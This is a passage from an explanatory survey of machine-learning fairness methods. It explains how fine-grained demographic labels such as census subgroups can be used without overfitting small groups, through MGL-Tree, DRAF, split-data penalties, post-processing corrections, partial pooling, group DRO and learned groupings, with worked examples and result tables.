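| *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* | Online comments | Group DRO, resampling | Any mention of gender or religion; specific mentions | No significant difference |
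| *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* | Images and text | Group DRO, resampling | A and Y; A, Y and S | Finer slightly better, within the variation between runs |
| Lee and colleagues | Court records | Penalty on differences in predictions | Two ethnic groups; all ethnic groups and gender | Finer gave more even predictions, at some cost in accuracy |
| *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* | Skin photographs | Separate models, equal training sizes | Types 1–4 together; types 1–2 and 3–4 | Finer better, significantly so for types 1–2 |
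| *STaR-DRO* | Annotated text | Reweighting of difficult groups | Codes; sub-codes | Coarser slightly better |

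## How can fine labels be used without overfitting small groups?

A developer who has fine labels can use them where the data support them and fall back on coarse labels elsewhere. Researchers have proposed several methods for this, which differ mainly in how much they learn from a small group's own data, from a whole prediction rule to a single cut-off.

### Letting the data choose the level

Deng and Hsu (2024), in *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups*, propose a method for groups that form a tree, where any two groups are either nested or have no members in common. The census categories fit this description. Everyone is at the root, Asian Pacific Islanders form one branch, and Hmong people form a smaller branch inside it. The algorithm, MGL-Tree, first trains a predictor on everyone. It then visits the groups from coarsest to finest and takes three steps for each one:

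1. It trains a new predictor on that group's members alone.
2. On the group's training data, it compares the new predictor's error with the error of the predictor the group inherits from its parent.
3. If the new predictor's error is lower by at least a set margin, the group adopts it. Otherwise the group keeps its parent's predictor.

A Hmong person's prediction might therefore come from a predictor trained on Hmong people, on all Asian Pacific Islanders or on the whole population.

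The margin is needed because the comparison uses training data, on which a small group's own predictor can look better by luck. Deng and Hsu set the margin for group g at

18 × √( (2 log(|G||H|) + log(8/δ)) / n_g ),

where n_g is the number of training examples in the group, |G| is the number of groups and |H| is the number of predictors that training can choose from. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final error in every group is then within two margins of the best that any available predictor could achieve for that group. A similar result covers infinite families of predictors, such as linear models.

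Applied literally, this margin would block almost every fine label. Even with two groups, two candidate predictors and δ = 0.05, it exceeds 1 for any group of fewer than about 2,500 people, so no improvement could be large enough. With 11 groups and 1,000 candidates, a group would need about 8.5 million members for the margin to fall to 0.03. The useful part is the margin's dependence on group size. Suppose a developer keeps that dependence but uses a much smaller margin of 1.5/√n_g.

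| | Large group | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 100 |
| Error of the parent's predictor | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Error of the group's own predictor | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Improvement | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Margin | 0.015 | 0.15 |
| Predictor used | Its own | Its parent's |

The improvement is the same in both groups, but in the small one it amounts to three people. The algorithm would adopt the small group's own predictor only if it classified 15 more people correctly than the parent group's predictor.

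Other ways of using a tree of groups have weaker guarantees than MGL-Tree. Splitting a coarse group into ten equal fine groups and training a separate predictor for each makes the coarse group's bound √10 (about 3.2) times larger, because each predictor is trained on only a tenth of the group's data. An earlier algorithm, Prepend, arranges its group predictors in a list instead of a tree, and its bound depends on the share of people in the smallest group. If that group were ten times smaller, the bound would more than double for every other group too. MGL-Tree's bound for a group depends on that group's own size and on the logarithm of the number of groups.

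Deng and Hsu tested MGL-Tree on twelve datasets from the census survey behind ACSIncome. Nine cover income, employment and public health insurance in New York, California and Florida, and three cover the same three outcomes across 18 states. The groups in the single-state datasets combined race and sex with either age or education, while those in the 18-state datasets combined state and race with either sex or age. For six kinds of model, from logistic regression to large collections of decision trees, they compared MGL-Tree with a predictor trained on everyone and one trained only on the group in question.

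MGL-Tree matched or beat both across the datasets, although the gains were often small, and smallest for flexible models. The group level it used varied by task. For Californian employment, it mostly used predictors trained on the finest groups and made clearly fewer errors than a single predictor for everyone. For Californian income, it often used a predictor trained on everyone or on a whole racial group. Prepend mostly used the finest groups' predictors for income and did worse in many groups, which Deng and Hsu attribute to overfitting.

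These results support choosing the level by experiment, as Wang and colleagues advised, but they concern accuracy, not equality. A method that minimises each group's error can leave a large TPR gap, as in the example where one group had far more graduates than the other. Deng and Hsu acknowledge that their goal conflicts with definitions of fairness that require equal rates. The racial groups were also coarse. One label, "R6+", appears to combine Asian people, Pacific Islanders, people of other races and multiracial people, so the experiment did not test whether Hmong people should share a predictor with Japanese people.

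### Constraining only groups that are large enough

Fairness constraints can also use fine labels selectively. DRAF, which Kim and colleagues based on their bound on fairness overfitting, constrains every group defined by one attribute, such as women, or by two. It adds the finest groups only if their share of the data exceeds a threshold, γ. In the data on American communities, 18 two-valued attributes give 36 single-attribute groups and up to 612 two-attribute groups, but only five of the finest groups contain more than 1 percent of the records.

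Comparing hundreds of groups one by one in every training step would be slow, so DRAF combines the comparisons. For each constrained group, it codes a person as +1 if they belong to the group and −1 if they don't. It then combines each person's codes into a single number, using one weight per group. A small auxiliary model is trained to predict that number from the classifier's score. If it succeeds, the scores must differ between members and non-members of some group. Training alternates between improving the auxiliary model and the group weights, and changing the classifier to make the prediction harder. Kim and colleagues prove that the resulting measure is never smaller than the largest gap among the constrained groups. In their experiments, almost all the weight ended up on one group, so the combined comparison was nearly equivalent to searching for the worst-treated group.

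The minimum group size, γ, was chosen on validation data. For each candidate γ, the strength of the fairness penalty was varied to plot accuracy against unfairness, and the γ with the best curve overall was kept. This gave 1 percent for the Adult census data and the communities data, but 0.1 percent for a set of 3,365 online comments. That is about three comments, so the threshold excluded almost nothing.

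A developer can learn little about the smallest groups from this procedure, because the measure of unfairness multiplies each group's gap by its size and the communities validation set has only about 200 records, far fewer than the number of groups. A developer could instead choose the precision needed and calculate how many positive cases a group must have to reach it. For example, at a TPR of 0.7, a standard error of 0.05 requires 84 positive cases.

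On Adult and a Dutch census dataset, DRAF did about as well as both GRY and a penalty on single attributes alone. Its advantage was clearest on the communities data, where the groups were smallest. There it beat the single-attribute penalty on both single-attribute and fine-group fairness, and beat GRY on single-attribute fairness. However, the fine-group measure was again weighted by group size.

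DRAF can also use records with incomplete group labels. When Kim and colleagues deleted some of the group labels in Adult, DRAF applied only the constraints whose membership it could still determine, while GRY had to discard those records. DRAF achieved the better trade-off between accuracy and fairness. A census record that says "Asian" without naming a finer group could similarly count towards the coarse constraint and be left out of the fine ones.

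In *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) add fairness constraints only for groups that a candidate classifier treats too unfairly. Mixed-integer optimisation solves problems in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, such as 1 if an attribute is part of a group's definition and 0 if not. Their procedure finds a candidate classifier, searches for the group it treats most unfairly, and adds a constraint for that group if its unfairness exceeds the limit γ. It repeats these steps until the search finds no such group. For a task on public health insurance in California, the attributes define about 56 million possible groups, but the procedure used an average of only ten constraints.

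The unfairness measure is the size-weighted one from Kearns and colleagues, applied to false positive rates. In most of the experiments, γ was 0.01 and the training set had 10,000 people, so a group with fewer than 100 true negatives could never trigger a constraint. The method therefore leaves sparse groups unprotected, which the paper acknowledges is inadequate for reducing intersectional bias.

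For larger groups, the constraint held fairly well on new data, with violations mostly below 1.5 times the limit. If 5 percent of people are true negatives in a given group, 1.5 times the limit is a gap of 30 percentage points, where the constraint allowed 20. The search also found groups with notably more unfairness than GRY's faster search did, so a classifier that passes GRY's own check may still exceed the limit.

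Both methods decide which groups to protect partly by their share of the data, but statistical precision depends on the number of cases. A group with 1,500 positive cases in a dataset of a million people makes up 0.15 percent of the data, but its TPR has a standard error of about 0.01. A 1 percent threshold would exclude this group for no statistical reason.

### Setting the penalty on separate data

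A developer who keeps a small group in the constraint can still make it harder for the model to satisfy the constraint by luck. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers*, Cotter and colleagues train the model on one half of the training data and use the other half to determine how heavily to penalise each group's violation. If the model closes a gap by memorising a few people in the first half, the gap will probably remain in the second, and the penalty will keep rising.

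They prove a bound on how much the violations can grow between the second half and new data. The bound does not depend on how flexible the model is, because the second half is used only to set one penalty weight per constraint. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is roughly B × √(m/N), where m is the number of constraints, N is the number of people in the second half, and B is the range of values one person can contribute to a constraint.

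The next table shows their results on test data, averaged over 100 runs. A violation is how far the worst-treated group falls outside the limit, so a negative number means every group is inside it. Both constrained versions used the same training data in total.

| Dataset | Test error, one dataset | Test error, two datasets | Violation, one dataset | Violation, two datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
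| Communities | 0.173 | 0.199 | 0.022 | −0.008 |
| Business matching | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.073 | 0.072 |
| Adult | 0.156 | 0.169 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| COMPAS | 0.353 | 0.378 | 0.038 | 0.004 |

On three of the four datasets, splitting the data at least halved the violation and raised the error rate by 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points. Most of the groups in those three were large. In the communities data, for instance, each group was half of all communities, such as those with an above-average share of Hispanic residents. Business matching, the Google task with 16 countries, was the only dataset that included groups with very little data, and splitting made no difference there. That might be because of the small groups or because the model was less prone to memorising.

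The bound becomes useless when a group is tiny. The constraint turns a group's missed positives into a rate by dividing by the share of all people who are in the group and have a positive label. If that share is 0.001, one missed person counts as 1,000, so B is 1,000. With 15,000 people split in half and 11 constraints, B × √(m/N) is about 38, but a gap can't exceed 1. For a group with 1,500 positive cases instead of 15, it is 0.38.

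Splitting the data would also leave a group with 15 positive cases with only seven or eight in each half. The standard error of the TPR used to set the group's penalty would rise from 0.12 to about 0.17, and the model would have half as many examples from which to learn to recognise the group's high earners. If the model memorises the cases in the half it is trained on, a heavier penalty may change little.

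### Correcting a finished model

Wang and colleagues expected post-processing to tolerate finer labels because it fits so few numbers for each group, but fitting even one number requires enough data. Suppose a developer sets a cut-off so that the classifier finds about 70 percent of a group's positive cases in a sample. If the sample has 15 positive cases, the true TPR will typically be about 11 percentage points away from the target. With 150 cases, the typical distance is about 4 points. Fitting a cut-off avoids searching through many possible rules, but it is still subject to sampling noise. The cut-off also has to be set on data the model has not memorised, as Narla's random forests showed.

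A correction can be more flexible than a cut-off and still be simpler than the model. Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *FRAPPÉ*, start from a finished model that ignores fairness and add a small correction to its score:

corrected score = original score + T(x),

where x is the person's features. They choose T to minimise

average change in predictions + λ × unfairness.

The first term keeps the new predictions close to the original ones. It needs neither true labels nor group labels, so it can use everyone in the dataset. Only the unfairness term needs group labels, and it can be any penalty designed for an in-training method. Since T depends on a person's features, the developer doesn't need to know anyone's group when the model is in use.

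For linear and logistic regression, they prove that this objective has the same solution as training with the penalty from the start if the correction is as flexible as the model. So any protection against overfitting must come from using a simpler correction or fitting the two parts separately.

They tested this on Adult with MinDiff, the penalty that pushes two groups' scores closer together. They measured fairness as the difference in false positive rates between men and women. They used the whole training set to train the model to predict income, but varied the share of people with a gender label from 100 percent to 1 and 0.1 percent. Adult has 48,842 records, so 0.1 percent is fewer than 50 people.

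When everyone had a gender label, ordinary MinDiff produced a small gap on both training and test data. When 0.1 percent had one, it overfit as described earlier, closing the training gap while the test gap kept growing. Stopping training early prevented this, but the network had not yet learned to predict income well. The result was hardly better than an unconstrained model with a random share of its predictions replaced by the favourable answer.

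The separate correction reached similarly small gaps with fewer prediction errors, even without early stopping. It had one layer of 64 units, compared with three layers of 128 in the original network. The original network had already learned to predict income from everyone's data, so the gender labels for a few dozen people affected only the correction.

This experiment is relevant to fine labels because its penalty depended on so few people. But it used two large groups with few labelled members, whereas finer labels divide people into many small groups. If 50 labelled people were split among ten fine groups, each group would have about five, too few for any method to measure its TPR.

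The correction is also faster to train. Tracing the trade-off between error and fairness for MinDiff on Adult took 12 minutes with the correction, including training the original model, and 85 minutes without it. A developer could train the original model once and then compare corrections based on coarse and fine labels. Unlike the three-level census experiment, that comparison would change only the fairness constraint.

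There is also some evidence that simpler models help in-training methods. When Němeček and colleagues penalized the number of features in their linear models, more than half of the coefficients fell to zero, and accuracy mostly stayed similar. Unfairness on test data also often fell notably in the versions that used the broader definition of a group.

### Borrowing from related groups

With partial pooling, a small group keeps its own label but borrows part of its estimate from the coarse group. For a TPR, the estimate is

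w × (fine group's measured TPR) + (1 − w) × (coarse group's TPR), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Here σ is the standard error of the fine group's measured rate, and τ is the standard deviation of the true rates among the fine groups inside the coarse one. The corrected variance that Lum and colleagues proposed is an estimate of τ². The group's own data get most of the weight when the fine groups differ a lot or the group has many cases, because w is then close to 1, and w is close to 0 when the fine groups differ little or the group has few cases.

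In the invented example from the first section, the measured TPR was 0.45 for Hmong high earners and 0.725 for all Asian Pacific Islanders. Here, τ is 0.05 and the standard error is based on a TPR of 0.7.

| Hmong positive cases | Weight on their own rate | Partially pooled TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| 150 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| 1,500 | 0.95 | 0.46 |

The two rates get equal weight when τ equals σ. This is the break-even point for sharing a label, where using only the fine group's rate gives the same expected squared error as using only the coarse group's rate. Partial pooling halves that error.

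A fairness penalty could use these pooled rates instead of the raw ones. With 15 positive cases, each person's influence on the penalty would fall to about a seventh, so the classifier would gain less by fitting individuals. But the measured gap between Hmong people and the coarse group would also shrink, from 0.275 to about 0.04. If the gap is real, the penalty will correct too little of it. Size-weighting has the same drawback, but partial pooling depends on the group's own number of cases, so a group with 1,500 positives keeps almost its full weight however large the rest of the dataset is.

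The same approach works for whole prediction rules. Give each fine group its own coefficients, written as a shared set β plus a deviation d_g, and minimise

average loss + μ × Σ_g ‖d_g‖²,

where ‖d_g‖² is the sum of the squared deviations and μ sets how strongly the groups share. A very large μ gives everyone one rule, and μ = 0 gives each group a separate rule. In between, small groups stay closer to the shared rule without any special treatment. Among 15,000 people, a group of 30 contributes 0.2 percent of the average loss and a group of 3,000 contributes 20 percent, but the penalty on a deviation of a given size is the same for both.

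This is a simple form of multitask learning, in which a model learns several related tasks together. Neural networks often share most of their layers across tasks and give each task its own final layer, as the DomainInd method does for groups. Deng and Hsu note the danger of "negative transfer", where data from one task make predictions worse on another.

Group DRO, which trains on whichever group has the highest loss, accounts for group size in another way. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2020), Sagawa and colleagues found that the method did little for networks that could memorise their training data, because every group's training loss was already close to zero. Stronger regularisation, through either a large penalty on the weights or early stopping, gave much better worst-group accuracy. They also proposed adding C/√n_g to each group's training loss before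 picking the highest, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant the developer chooses.

With C = 2, the adjustment adds 0.20 to the loss of a group of 100 and 0.02 to that of a group of 10,000. If their training losses are 0.15 and 0.30, the adjusted losses are 0.35 and 0.32, so training now concentrates on the small group. The adjustment is larger for small groups because their training loss is likely to understate their loss on new people. MGL-Tree uses a term of the same form to make a small group's own predictor harder to adopt. Group DRO uses it to give small groups more weight in training, so it needs regularisation to stop the network from memorising them.

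Later experiments show how much group DRO can gain from accurate fine labels. In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022) trained networks to classify photographs of celebrities as blond or not blond. Only 6 percent of the blond people were men. Group DRO with fine labels raised accuracy on the worst-served group from 40.3 percent with ordinary training to 89.3 percent, while overall accuracy fell from 95.7 to 92.8 percent. On a set of handwritten digits from which they had removed 95 percent of the eights, accuracy on the worst-served group rose less, from 93.9 to 96.8 percent. On photographs of skin lesions, there was no clear gain. The celebrity dataset has about 200,000 images, so even its rare groups are far larger than the smallest ones in the census experiment.

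### Groups that nobody labelled

Sohoni and colleagues designed GEORGE for cases where the useful fine groups have no labels. It trains an ordinary network, clusters the examples in each class by the numbers the network computes just before its final decision, and uses the clusters as the groups in group DRO. On photographs of birds, where most land birds appeared against land and most water birds against water, this raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3 to 76.2 percent. On the celebrity photographs, it raised worst-group accuracy from 40.3 to only 53.7 percent. Clusters based on a different, pretrained network raised the celebrity result to 87.3 percent, but did worse than GEORGE's usual clusters on the other datasets.

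In *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025) learn the groups and the prediction rules together. One network assigns each person to a group, and each group has its own logistic regression. The goal is for each group to do at least as well with its own rule as with a shared rule or another group's rule. On its own, the network tended to put almost everyone in one group, so Cai and colleagues added a penalty for unequal group sizes, which also reduces the risk of creating a group too small to learn from.

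Accuracy on the Adult data was 83.4 percent with two learned groups, 81.3 percent with a single logistic regression and 80.7 percent with separate regressions by race. On 1,000 German credit records, it was 74.2 percent with learned groups, 70.7 percent with a single model and 65.9 percent with separate models by sex. On all five real datasets, separate models by recorded attribute were less accurate than a single model, although sometimes only slightly. The learned groups have an advantage in this comparison because the network that assigns them makes the system more flexible than one logistic regression. The results also measure accuracy rather than gaps in TPR.

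For an attribute such as skin tone, which varies continuously, someone has to decide where one group ends and the next begins. Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, place the boundaries where they reveal the most unequal treatment. They maximise

Σ_k (share of people in group k) × (group k's positive rate − overall positive rate)².

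With two groups, this equals π(1 − π) × (difference in positive rates)², where π is one group's share. Two equal halves with rates 20 points apart score 0.0100, while a group of 5 percent whose rate is 40 points from everyone else's scores only 0.0076. Using this formula therefore avoids tiny groups that might stand out by chance, but it can miss a small group with a much larger disadvantage. On two sets of face photographs, the learned boundaries revealed more detailed patterns than standard skin-tone categories did. Adjusting the scores group by group then improved fairness with little effect on accuracy.

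Wang and colleagues objected that an algorithm that redraws groups may put people where they do not belong, and their objection applies to all these methods. In the celebrity photographs, GEORGE found a cluster that contained 88 percent of the blond men, but only 14 percent of the images in that cluster showed blond men. Such a cluster can still improve training, because giving it more weight also gives blond men more weight. But it would be a poor basis for identifying blond men or reporting how well the model performs on them.

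Experts could review the groups before anyone uses them. In the skin-lesion data, GEORGE often separated a cluster of benign images in which at least 77 percent of the lesions had needed a biopsy, compared with less than 7 percent in each of the other clusters. A dermatologist could recognise these as the harder cases and decide whether they deserve separate attention. Groups are harder to review when they have no simple description. Cai and colleagues wrote a rule based on race, sex and age that roughly reproduced their two learned groups in the COMPAS court records. Models trained on the groups defined by this rule were 62.5 percent accurate, compared with 64.7 percent for the learned groups and 62.0 percent for a division by race, though the differences are not much larger than the variation between runs.

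The consequences of putting someone in the wrong group also depend on how the developer uses the groups. GEORGE's clusters affect only the weights in training, and the finished model applies one rule to everyone. In Cai and colleagues' method, the learned group determines which rule applies to a person, so someone in the wrong group may get a different decision. With either method, developers who have collected self-reported group labels can still evaluate the finished model on those groups.
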